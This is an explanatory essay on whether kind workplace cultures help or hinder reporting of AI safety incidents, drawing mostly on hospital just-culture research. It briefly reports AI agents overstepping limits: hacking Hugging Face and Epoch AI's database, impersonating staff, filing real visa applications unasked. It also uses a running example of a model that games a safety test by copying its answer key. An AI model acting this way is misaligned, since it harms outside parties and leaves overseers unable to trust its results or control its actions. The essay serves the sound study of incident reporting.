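# Does a gentle workplace culture help or hinder the reporting of AI safety incidents?

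## What counts as a gentle culture and what counts as a report

Incident reporting means that people who work with a hazardous system tell others about its failures and close calls, so that the causes can be fixed before something worse happens. Hospitals and airlines have run reporting schemes for decades. AI companies are newer to it. OpenAI began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally in September 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Automated monitors catch many failures in AI systems, but people still report a large share. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.

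The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and transport accidents, listed what deters people from reporting in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997): the extra work, doubt that management will act, perhaps a wish to forget the incident and, above all, distrust and the fear of reprisals. He expressed that distrust as two questions: "Will I get my colleagues into trouble? Will I get into trouble?" A kind workplace should make people worry less about themselves, which would encourage reporting. But it could easily make them worry more about their colleagues, because people hate to make trouble for those they like. Courtesy can also discourage reporting if people come to treat bad news as rude.

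### Kindness, courtesy and blame

People often confuse several terms for a pleasant workplace, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an engineer at an AI company reads a log and sees that a model passed a safety test by finding and copying the answer key. A colleague ran the test, and his product launches tomorrow on the basis of that score.

A *gentle culture* is a workplace where people treat each other warmly, respond to mistakes with sympathy and rarely use harsh words. An engineer there can be fairly sure that nobody will shout if she reports an incident, but she may still not report it.

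*Niceness* is the habit of avoiding remarks that might upset or embarrass a colleague, even when they are true and useful. An employee is being nice in this sense if she keeps quiet about a problem until after the launch because her colleague has worked so hard on it. If she instead asks him over coffee whether anyone ever looked into how the model scored so well, she is using *mitigated speech*, a warning softened into a hint, a question or a suggestion. He may well take her question for a compliment.

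*Civility* concerns only manner. A civil person doesn't insult people, show contempt or talk over others. The engineer can be perfectly civil while saying that the score is false and the launch should stop.

*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Amy Edmondson, whose hospital study found more reported errors in nursing units with better leadership, did much to popularize the term. The belief is about the consequences of speaking up, so it can exist without warmth, as in a blunt team whose members have seen each other object and come to no harm. It can also be missing from a warm team whose members turn cold only when someone objects.

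The remaining two terms concern what happens to the colleague after she speaks up. In a *blame-free culture*, nobody is punished for any error or unsafe act. According to a later account by Reason, quoted in Brazier's *just culture* (2008), the phrase "no-blame culture" flourished in the 1990s. Reason thought the idea "neither feasible nor desirable". A small share of unsafe acts are egregious, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, and he expected staff to find an amnesty for those neither credible nor fair. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* sets out a further argument, that without a line between acceptable and unacceptable acts anything goes, so people have no reason to report a deviation. This argument seems weaker, because the engineer in the example wants the launch delayed and may not want anyone punished.

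A *just culture* is a rule for responding to error that excuses honest mistakes but still holds people to account for reckless or deliberate acts. (European aviation law has its own legal definition.) Under such a rule, what happens to the colleague depends on what he knew and chose to do. People disagree somewhat about what accountability should involve. Geraghty, in *Just Culture*, aligns the idea with restorative justice, which aims for learning and change rather than retribution. Either way, the rule gives the engineer a fair idea of how her report will affect him, which a merely gentle company does not.

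### Where honest error ends

A rule of that kind needs a way to sort conduct. The most familiar one in healthcare comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked on aviation safety before he turned to hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) he described three classes:

- *Human error* is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing.
- *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut that raises the risk, taken by someone who does not see the danger or wrongly thinks it justified. Marx's example is the nurse who skips the second identity check because she knows her patient.
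- *Recklessness* is a choice to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Barger, Marella and Charney (2011), in *Gap Assessment of Hospitals' Adoption of the Just Culture Principles*, define it as a choice to "consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk".

Managers are supposed to console someone who made an error, coach someone who took a shortcut and discipline someone who was reckless. The colleague with the launch could be any of the three. He may have left the answer key in the test folder by accident. He may have skipped reading the logs because the deadline was close and earlier models had never cheated. Or he may have seen that the model copied the answers, understood that the score was meaningless, and sent it to the people approving the launch anyway.

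Marx's scheme has changed over time. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, had "four evils": human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) counts five behaviours in his 2019 summary. The underlying principle, that people should be judged by their choices and not by the outcome, has changed less. Marx told PSNet that hospitals had tended towards "no harm, no foul", pursuing whoever last touched an injured patient and ignoring bad choices when nobody was hurt. This matters a good deal for near misses, which by definition cause no harm, because a company that reacts only to harm will not learn much from a model that cheated the day before launch.

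The line between a shortcut and recklessness also depends on local habit. Everyone considers a surgeon reckless for refusing to scrub before an operation, Marx said, yet doctors on their rounds probably follow hand-washing standards only about half the time, and their hospitals accept it. If every team at an AI company skims its test logs in launch week, skimming will look like normal work there too.

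Reason uses the substitution test for the same purpose and credits it to Neil Johnston. Whoever applies the test imagines replacing the person whose act contributed to the accident with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. They then judge whether the substitute would probably have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, blame has no useful role and will tend to hide faults in the system. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same or something similar.

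The test is good protection against hindsight. Taken alone, it would also excuse any bad habit that is common enough, since a substitute doctor would probably skip the hand-washing too. Reason guarded against this by placing the test late in a longer series of questions:

1. Did the person intend the act, and also its consequences? If both, it may be sabotage.
2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance?
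3. Did the person knowingly break safe operating procedures? If so, were those procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? Where they were, the act is a possible reckless violation. Where they were not, the system induced it.
4. Only for someone who did not knowingly break the rules does the substitution test apply. A person who fails it may have been negligent, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the failure. A person who passes made a blameless error, though a history of unsafe acts may call for retraining or counselling.

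Companies can adopt this vocabulary without adopting the practice. When Pennsylvania's patient safety authority surveyed the state's hospitals in 2007, 59% of those that replied said they had a just culture fully in place. Barger and colleagues then had ten volunteer hospitals check their own documents. Seven met fewer than half of the scored items, and only one had policies that defined Marx's three behaviours. Ten volunteers are a small sample, but ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes the same pattern from consulting work, in which hospitals quickly affirm that they have a just culture but direct observation contradicts them. An AI company's announcement that it does not punish honest mistakes deserves similar caution.

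### From noticing to answering

Reporting has to go through six steps before it does much good. Somebody notices the event, recognises it as a problem and tells another person. Somebody then *escalates* the concern, which means passing it to a person with the authority to stop or change the work, and that person acts. Finally, the people who spoke up hear what the investigation found and what changed (*feedback to reporters*).

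Culture has little to do with noticing an incident, which depends mostly on logs, monitors, workload and who is on duty. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) notes that Trajectory's own account mentions a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

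Recognising an incident depends on training and on a clear idea of what to look for. Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which a new reporting scheme drew more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce accidents. In a follow-up, participants learned how to recognise and interpret critical incidents, and the severity of injuries fell by 56%, though accidents were as frequent as before. The evidence is modest and concerns ordinary workplace injuries, but Reason concluded from it that people need to be very clear about what constitutes an incident, and that this is not always obvious. Culture affects recognition through habit, since an engineer who has watched ten models game their tests may see the eleventh case as a quirk rather than an incident.

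Culture most directly affects whether people tell someone about an incident. A gentle workplace may have plenty of both psychological safety, which makes it easier to speak, and niceness, which makes it harder.

The problem recurs at every level of escalation, because each person who passes the message on may soften it. An engineer might say that the model copied the answers, while her director hears only of "some noise in the evaluations". Reporting procedures matter too. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. That warning was between organisations, but an internal one can just as easily go to an inbox that nobody with authority reads.

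Whether anyone acts on a report probably depends more on deadlines, money and authority than on manners, although niceness can get in the way when a manager cannot bear to cancel a well-liked team's launch. The last step is replying to the reporter. Reason wrote that, apart from a loss of trust, few things stifle reporting more than the perceived absence of any useful outcome. If so, a company that thanks every reporter kindly but changes nothing could receive fewer reports than a brusque one that fixes problems.

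These steps also make it harder to measure a culture by counting reports. The *reporting rate* is the number of reports that people file per unit of work. It rises when more incidents occur, but also when staff notice or recognise more of them, or become more willing to report them.

### Whose conduct the report describes

People risk different things depending on what they report, so what encourages one kind of report may do nothing for another. A nurse who reports giving the wrong dose is describing her own mistake. An engineer who reports that a colleague skipped a check, or that a manager has decided to launch too early, is describing someone else's conduct. A tester who reports that a model did something strange may be describing something that is nobody's fault.

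With self-reports, the obvious obstacle is fear for oneself, and a promise of leniency addresses it directly. US aviation rules, for instance, spare pilots a penalty for many inadvertent violations that they report themselves. For reports about colleagues a pardon for the reporter is beside the point, because the person at risk is someone else. Barger and colleagues also asked leaders in their ten hospitals how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

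| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Managers will talk to employees who are doing something unsafe | 1.06 |
| Employees will report their own mistakes that harmed a patient | 0.83 |
| Employees will report their own mistakes that could have harmed a patient | 0.31 |
| Co-workers will talk to employees who are doing something unsafe | 0.26 |

These are leaders' opinions, not counts of what staff did, and speaking privately to a colleague is not the same as making a formal report. Even so, the leaders had about as little confidence in people correcting their peers as in people admitting near misses.

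Reports about systems ought to be the easiest to make, because a tester who sees a model behave unexpectedly has no error to confess and may have nobody to accuse. The more likely obstacles are that the behaviour looks trivial or that reporting it will delay someone's work. Hoefer (2026) recounts one case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it without being told to. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, is for events like this, which the company calls "unexpected or concerning model behavior".

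But a report about a system can also become a report about people, because somebody configured the test, set the permissions and was meant to be watching. Trajectory Labs' account of its agents' behaviour also described its own lapse in supervision. In the launch example the model cheated, but the colleague will face the consequences of the report and may have to explain why he did not read the log.

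Much of the best evidence on reporting comes from hospitals and aviation, where people often report their own errors. At AI companies, the reports that matter are often about colleagues' decisions or about systems. A finding that nurses admit more mistakes when there is less blame may therefore not apply to an engineer who has made no mistake but would disappoint a friend by reporting. The purpose of a reporting scheme matters too. A report about a colleague tends to raise questions of both learning and accountability, and Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and observed that systems serving both purposes are rare, because the prospect of penalties deters the people whose information is needed for learning.

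### What counts as an AI incident

Staff need some idea of what an incident is to recognise one, but Wei and Heim wrote that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged as of July 2025. Their working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have done so. They distinguish incidents from *hazards*, which are flaws in a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world.

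In late 2026 there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident. In July of that year, Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require harm to have happened, while others also include events that might have caused it. Two later documents also differ on whether harm is required. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, defines an incident by actual consequences such as injury or loss of property. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide published in October by the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, uses the US government's current term for advanced AI in its title. It defines a "control incident" as any significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's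 policies, controls or security measures. Such an incident can happen during development, testing or use, whether or not it affects anyone outside. The guide defines a near miss separately, as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The model that copied the answer key shows how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Does the cheating model count? |
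|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024) | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, and mostly grave harm | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Usually; one clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Very unlikely, since that clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
| AI Incident Database, a public archive | No, "near harm" is enough | Arguably |
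| World Internet Conference | Yes | No |
| NIST, "control incident" | No | Probably, if the action was significant |

The narrow legal definitions have already excluded a real incident. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but California officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold, as GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. By the end of November no agent break-out had clearly met the American states' definition, according to Fischer and Presta. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events in training, evaluation and internal use. Until lawmakers do that, no clear legal duty to report covers much of what an engineer might see before a launch, and whether anyone passes it on depends largely on her company's rules and the people around her.

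A broad definition is the most useful for studying who speaks up inside a company. An *incident* is an event in which a system or person caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. These definitions do not settle whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The 20 visa applications could reasonably be counted either way.

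## Nursing units with better leadership and more reported errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a large Harvard study of drug errors in hospitals. She examined whether nursing units with good leaders and good working relationships made fewer errors. She expected that they would, but investigators detected more errors in the units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and of each other. Edmondson suspected that these units were more willing to talk about mistakes, not more careless. Later research on psychological safety builds on that idea.

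### Eight units in two hospitals

Edmondson published the result in 1996. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her article, she compared eight randomly selected units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors. They read patients' charts and informally visited the units every day, and they collected confidential written reports. Edmondson added the errors that injured a patient to those that could have. The total ranged from 2.3 per 1,000 patient days in one unit to 23.7 in another (one patient day is one patient spending one day in the unit). CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) asked readers, as a trick question, which of these two units they would rather be treated in.

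Edmondson measured leadership and team climate with a survey sent to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. She averaged the answers for each unit and checked whether units that scored high on the survey also ranked high for errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| What staff rated | Correlation with detected errors |
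|---|---|
| Nurse manager's coaching | .74 |
| Direction setting | .74 |
| Quality of relationships in the unit | .74 |
| Performance of the unit | .76 |
| Willingness to report errors | .55 (not significant) |
| Mistakes are not held against you | .44 (not significant) |

Sicker patients need more drugs, which gives staff more chances to err, but differences in severity of illness don't appear to explain the relationship. It became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for them. She also found no relationship between leadership or climate and drug injuries that involved no human error, which makes it less likely that the investigators were looking harder in the friendlier units.

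The most informative result is in a note to the article, which separates errors by how the investigators learned of them. The manager's coaching had a correlation of .79 with errors known only because somebody volunteered them, and .31, which is not statistically significant, with errors that also showed up in the charts. One would expect this difference if good managers affected whether people reported errors more than whether they made them. With only eight units, though, some of the gap could be chance.

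Edmondson also had a second researcher observe each unit and interview its staff. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, without having seen the survey answers or the error counts. His ranking was "strikingly consistent" with the error rates, although one unit clearly did not fit. In the most open unit, the nurse manager told him that a nonpunitive environment was essential. In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager had made her feel "on trial". In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson said that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

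The open units were kind to people who made errors, but they seem to have taken the errors seriously. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, quotes a nurse from one of them as saying "Mistakes are serious, because of the toxicity of the drugs", which the nurse gave as the reason you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager. Edmondson told the magazine that a manager's insincere invitation to speak can silence people even more effectively than open authoritarianism.

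This is thin evidence for such an influential idea. The correlations are based on only eight units, and 45% of the staff did not answer the survey. The two questions closest to the explanation, about willingness to report and about having mistakes held against you, produced the weakest correlations in the table. The explanation therefore depends largely on the observer's ranking and on the split between volunteered and charted errors. Edmondson wrote that actual errors are "confounded inextricably" with detected ones. She could show that detected errors varied with a unit's openness, but not whether the more open units made fewer errors, more or about the same number.

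### From nursing units to work teams

Edmondson used the term psychological safety in her 1999 study but not in her 1996 article. She distinguished it from permissiveness and constant good cheer, and also from closeness, because members of close groups can become reluctant to challenge one another.

The teams belonged to an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. A total of 427 members of 51 teams filled in a survey with items such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". The teams were also rated by 135 managers who received their work but did not belong to them. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback, experimenting and talking about errors. The correlation was .80 when members rated their own learning and .60 when the managers rated it. The lower figure is probably more reliable,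 since people who like their team may rate it highly on everything.

The outsiders also rated the work of psychologically safe teams more highly, apparently because those teams learned more. On its own, psychological safety predicted performance with a coefficient of .67. When Edmondson added learning behaviour to the calculation, the coefficient fell to .25 and was no longer significant.

The study has a few weaknesses as evidence about reporting. It counted neither errors nor reports. It also took its measurements at roughly one time, so talking about errors without being punished may be what made the teams feel safe. Edmondson defined psychological safety without reference to warmth, but in her early interviews she took members' interest in each other as people to be one sign of it. A team that scores well may therefore be both warm and safe, and the correlations don't show which of the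 two helps.

The interviews give some idea of how the two differ. The leader of one successful product team said that its members "bring conflict up directly". A colleague contrasted this with other teams, where people waited until after the meeting to share their frustrations privately in the hall. Those people may have been pleasant during the meeting.

### Safer practices and fewer reports

If good teams report more, then hospitals' own incident systems should receive more reports from them. Several larger studies have found the reverse.

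Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, surveyed 1,033 registered nurses in ten US Catholic hospitals and counted the medication errors that staff in 78 units reported to the hospitals' systems over the next six months. They mainly measured *safety organizing*, which includes habits such as discussing errors, learning from them and questioning how the unit works. This is close to what Edmondson called learning behaviour, yet units that did more of it reported fewer errors. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 29% fewer reports. Most units differed by much less than a point, so the gap between a typical unit and a fairly good one was closer to 11%.

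But trust in the nurse manager had the opposite relationship with reports. Nurses rated their manager's fairness and integrity. After adjustment for the unit's size, type and staffing, an extra point of trust was associated with about 22% more reported errors, though the unadjusted correlation was almost zero. In units with weak safety habits, those with a trusted manager reported more errors than those without. In units with strong habits, trust made little difference and was, if anything, associated with slightly fewer reports. One possible reading is that trust makes nurses more willing to report errors, and good habits reduce the number of errors.

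Vogus and Sutcliffe, however, argued that a high count of reported errors is not the mark of a good unit, because it does not go with other signs of safety. In their own data, nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to units with more reported errors. They also cited earlier findings that units with better safety practices or climates have fewer patient falls and fewer back injuries among nurses.

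The managers' ratings are weak support, because managers see the error reports and may well base their opinions on them. Injuries and infections are stronger evidence. Hofmann and Mark (2006) studied a random national sample of hospitals and found that a better safety climate, defined to include constructive responses to error, predicted fewer medication errors, back injuries and urinary tract infections. Whether a patient gets an infection depends little on a nurse's willingness to speak. So there is good reason to think that units with a better climate really are safer, and that some of the fall in their reported errors comes from making fewer errors.

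Chang and Mark also found fewer medication errors where the learning climate was better. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors* (2011), units with a poor learning climate reported more errors when registered nurses made up a smaller share of their staff. If reporting depended only on candour, a unit with a poor climate would report few errors whatever its staffing. It seems that either a shortage of registered nurses caused enough extra errors to outweigh any reluctance to report them, or registered nurses caught errors that would otherwise have been missed in a poor climate.

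More recent work on nurses supports Edmondson but uses a different kind of evidence. *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses* (Munn and Jones, 2019) surveyed 924 nurses in 50 units of one American teaching hospital. Nurses were more inclined to report errors if their unit had a good safety climate, if their manager invited and valued their views, and if they felt psychologically safe. Psychological safety partly explained the influence of the other two. Munn and colleagues published what appears to be the same project in 2023, and AHRQ PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023) gives the sample as over 650 nurses and managers.

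In the published version, nurses rated their own willingness to report errors. This measure does not require knowing how many errors occurred, but people do not always do what they say they would. A nurse who is happy in her unit may also rate both her manager and her own willingness to report more favorably. The large hospital culture surveys have the same weakness.

### Why a count of reports cannot settle the matter

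These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of reports is a product of two things:

*reports = errors that occurred × share of errors reported*

A better culture should lower the first and raise the second. Suppose that two units of the same size treat similar patients.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that occurred | 100 | 60 |
| Share reported | 20% | 50% |
| Reports filed | 20 | 30 |

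Unit B is safer and more candid than Unit A, but it files 50% more reports. A hospital director who sees only the bottom row will send inspectors to the wrong unit. If she rewards low counts, she will also discourage Unit B from reporting errors.

Which unit looks safer depends on how much more candid Unit B's staff are. If they reported only 30% of their errors, they would file 18 reports, and Unit B would correctly look safer than Unit A. If they reported more than a third, Unit B would look less safe. Candour may therefore have varied more than safety in the units Edmondson studied, and less than safety in those Vogus and Sutcliffe studied. The way each study counted errors probably also contributed to the difference in results. Edmondson's investigators asked about errors in confidence, whereas Vogus and Sutcliffe relied on what staff submitted to their employer.

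Real hospitals can differ by far more than the two units in the example. In *Relationships between nurse managers’ work activities, nurses’ job satisfaction, patient satisfaction*, two hospitals recorded nearly 10 and 15 times as many medication errors as a third. It is much easier to believe that staff at one hospital recorded more of their errors than that the hospital was 15 times as dangerous as another. Similarly, a company with tens of thousands of AI incidents under review might have unusually dangerous models or unusually good monitoring.

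### Finding the errors that nobody reported

To tell whether a unit makes more errors or only reports more of them, researchers have to find errors without relying on staff reports. When they do, they usually find that reporting systems miss most incidents. Members of the Harvard team found that only 6% of the drug injuries they had identified at one hospital had an incident report, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Incident reporting system does not detect adverse drug events* (2017). Medical Xpress (2015) reported that researchers found clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, in 27.4% of drug administrations at two Australian hospitals, and that none of these errors were in the incident systems.

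Staff often fail to report even the worst events. The inspector general of the US health department examined harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) notes that staff had filed no report for the vast majority of these events. According to DOTmed, the reporting systems captured about 14% of them, and only two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. For 62% of the events, administrators said that staff had not thought a report was called for, making this a more common explanation than fear. Clearer instructions might have changed that, though a kinder manager would not have. The inspector general's 2025 report found that hospitals still failed to capture nearly half of harm events, according to InpharmD, but that figure covers other surveillance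 systems as well as incident reports.

*Chart review* is the most direct check. Reviewers read a sample of patients' records, look for errors and count how many of them staff reported. Suppose they find 40% of the errors in each of the two units above, and that staff reported 8 of the 40 found in Unit A and 12 of the 24 found in Unit B. The reviewers can estimate that staff report 20% of errors in Unit A and 50% in Unit B. Dividing each unit's total reports by its reporting rate gives 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 errors in Unit A and 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 in Unit B, which correctly shows that Unit A had more errors. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

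The method assumes that reported errors are no more likely than unreported ones to appear in the chart, which is rarely quite true. Serious errors tend to appear in both reports and charts, which makes staff look more candid than they are and makes the estimated total too low. Nurses who report errors more readily may also record them more fully in charts. An AI company has an advantage because its systems can log what a model did even when it is embarrassing. The company could have people from outside the team read a random sample of test logs and check how many of the incidents they found had been reported.

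Reading whole charts is slow, so hospitals also use *trigger tools*, which are lists of clues that an error may have occurred. One clue is an order for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. A patient who suddenly needs it may have received too much morphine, so a reviewer reads that patient's chart closely. Trigger tools are faster than full review and don't depend on staff being willing to report errors, but they mostly find errors that had some effect on the patient, so they are poor at finding near misses.

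Near misses provide another check, because people can easily keep quiet about them. An overdose that puts a patient in intensive care is hard to hide, while a wrong dose that a nurse notices in time may be known only to her. A unit that reports plenty of harm but hardly any near misses is therefore probably leaving some errors unreported. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) reports the results of a thorough search, carried out in the larger study that Edmondson had joined. The investigators found 70 injuries caused by drug errors and 194 near misses, or nearly three near misses for every injury.

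Suppose Units A and B both have a true ratio of three to one, and staff in both report 60% of harmful errors.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors: occurred | 25 | 15 |
| Harmful errors: reported | 15 | 9 |
| Near misses: occurred | 75 | 45 |
| Near misses: reported | 5 | 21 |

The totals are still 20 and 30 reports, but Unit A now reports one near miss for every three harmful errors, while Unit B reports more than two near misses for every harmful error. The count of harmful errors alone also ranks the units correctly, because both units are equally candid about harm.

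The ratio can also mislead because it rises if staff report trivial events to look diligent, or if a unit gets better at catching errors before they reach the patient. In Leape and colleagues' data, nurses made 86% of these catches, and many of the errors they caught were physicians' mistakes. But only 2% of errors in giving the drug were caught, since usually nobody is left to check at that point. A unit whose errors mostly happen at the bedside will therefore have fewer near misses to report, however honest its nurses are.

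## Hospital programmes to reduce blame

The studies of nursing units compared teams that already differed in leadership and openness. A more direct test of whether punishment suppresses reports is to punish less and see whether reporting rises. Hospitals have been trying this for more than twenty years, usually under the name "just culture", but few have measured reporting well enough to show an effect. There is better evidence, though still not strong, that people report more when they hear what came of earlier reports.

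### What staff say about reporting

St. Jude's *Patient safety benefits when hospitals provide feedback to staff who report errors* (2016) describes an analysis by Jonathan Burlison, James Hoffman and their colleagues of survey answers from 223,412 people in 967 hospitals, collected between 2008 and 2011. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) developed the survey, in which respondents rated how likely staff were to report three kinds of mistake: those caught before they reached the patient, those that could not have done harm and those that could have. Among ten aspects of safety culture, feedback about errors had the strongest association with these ratings, however serious the mistake. People also expected more reporting where they thought the hospital would fix its systems instead of blaming individuals.

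Hoffman advised hospitals to thank staff for filing a report and to tell them what is being done about it. A gentle manager will probably thank them. Telling them what is being done is harder, because somebody has to first investigate the report and decide how to respond.

*Medical Error Reporting and Patient Safety* (Denny, 2017) gives an idea of the size of these effects. Denny used a later round of the same survey, with 384,997 respondents from 612 hospitals, and combined 20 of its questions into five factors. She estimated how well each factor predicted how often people thought their unit reported near misses and harmless errors, and how many reports they had filed themselves in the past year. In the table, a coefficient of 0 means a factor made no difference.

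| Factor | How often the unit reports errors | Reports the respondent filed |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and feedback | .416 | -.029 |
| Management support for safety | .237 | -.117 |
| Teamwork | .143 | .031 |
| Supervisor's attention to safety | .109 | .011 |
| Little fear of retribution | .105 | .033 |
| *Variation that all five account for* | *27.4%* | *1.7%* |

Denny constructed the factors to be uncorrelated, so the square of each factor's coefficient is roughly the share of the variation it accounts for. In the first column, communication and feedback accounts for about 17% and a lack of fear for about 1%. The gap is smaller than the labels suggest, because Denny's feedback factor includes whether staff speak up freely and feel able to question people with more authority, and both could equally count as signs that they are not afraid.

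Other analyses of the survey produced a similar ranking. In Lebanese hospitals, *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found a coefficient of .366 for feedback and a statistically insignificant .040 for nonpunitive response to error. Richter, McAlearney and Pennell (2015), in *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting*, found that feedback and organizational learning were the best predictors in American data.

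But in all of these studies, as in Munn and Jones's survey of nurses, the same people rated both the culture and the reporting, which weakens the evidence. Reporting could also lead to feedback, rather than the reverse, since a hospital can only give feedback about errors that somebody has reported.

The second column of the table is a reason to take this problem seriously. When people counted their own reports, the five factors together barely predicted how many they had filed, and those who thought better of management had filed slightly fewer. This may partly be because well-managed hospitals have fewer errors to report. Denny's sample also included clerks and administrators, who may think well of management and rarely see a drug error. She suggested that hospitals with targets for eliminating harm may also discourage reports without meaning to. In a second study, at a network of cancer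 hospitals, she asked staff whether they knew what to report and whether reporting was easy. Their answers helped to predict how many reports they filed, but only modestly.

Miller, Bhowmik and Ezinwa (2019), in *The relationship between safety culture and voluntary event reporting*, avoided part of the problem by looking at reports that staff had actually filed. They found more reports in outpatient practices with a better safety culture. Their study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show whether the better culture or the higher reporting came first.

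Feedback also doesn't seem to be enough to get people to report incidents when they are afraid. *Culture of Blame* describes two Croatian hospitals whose staff gave high marks for feedback and low marks for nonpunitive response. In the hospital with the better overall safety culture, only 14 respondents had reported an adverse event, although Croatian law obliges hospitals to report them. In 2014, 49 Croatian hospitals sent the national agency full reports, which contained a total of 17 events of the most serious kinds. Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for such a low number, but nobody compared these hospitals with similar ones where staff were less afraid.

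### Hospitals that adopted just culture

If less punishment leads to more reports, staff at hospitals that adopt just culture should first come to see their hospital as less punitive. AHRQ's survey measures this with a score for *nonpunitive response to error*. According to AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016), the score is the share of answers that disagree with three statements: that staff feel their mistakes are held against them, that a report feels like writing up the person and not the problem, and that staff worry about mistakes staying in their personnel file. In 2016 the average was 45%, the lowest of the survey's twelve scores.

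Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, asked American hospitals whether they had adopted just culture and compared their replies with their survey scores and public quality ratings. Of the 270 hospitals that replied, 211 had adopted it. Yet the national score for nonpunitive response had barely changed since 2007, and adopting just culture was not associated with the quality ratings. In a Physician's Weekly column (2018), a retired surgeon who was already sceptical of just culture adds that managers rated nonpunitive response about 20% higher than their staff did.

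Edwards also measured reporting indirectly, by asking how hospitals found cases for peer review, in which clinicians examine the quality of each other's care. Self-reporting was among the top three sources in only 25 hospitals, and these were no more likely than the rest to have adopted just culture. The 33 hospitals that rated the impact of just culture as strongly positive had somewhat better peer review, but this may be because well-run hospitals are good at both just culture and peer review.

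These results are disappointing for just culture, but they are not a fair test of it, because hospitals reported their own adoption. Barger and colleagues' study of Pennsylvania hospitals had shown that such reports can be weak evidence of actual adoption. Edwards may largely have measured the effect of announcing a just culture. He concluded that hospital leaders should be cautious about the model until someone proves that it works.

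The University of North Carolina's main hospital made a more thorough attempt. In 2006 it joined a year-long programme run by the state's quality centre and David Marx's firm, which teaches just culture. Celeste Mayer, the hospital's patient safety officer, told AHRQ that a team of managers, lawyers, nurses and doctors redrafted the disciplinary policy, but that the hospital took two years to approve it. The new policy required managers to work through Marx's questions before disciplining anyone and to document their decision. In serious cases, the employee relations department also had to check that managers had followed the principles. The hospital's score for nonpunitive response was still only 39% in 2008. It rose most between the 2008 and 2009 surveys, after the new policy came into force.

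The timing suggests that training and newsletters did little to reassure staff, who were waiting for the rules to change. But the evidence comes from one hospital, with no comparison group, and from the person who led the work. Mayer's account also covers how staff felt about punishment, not how much they reported.

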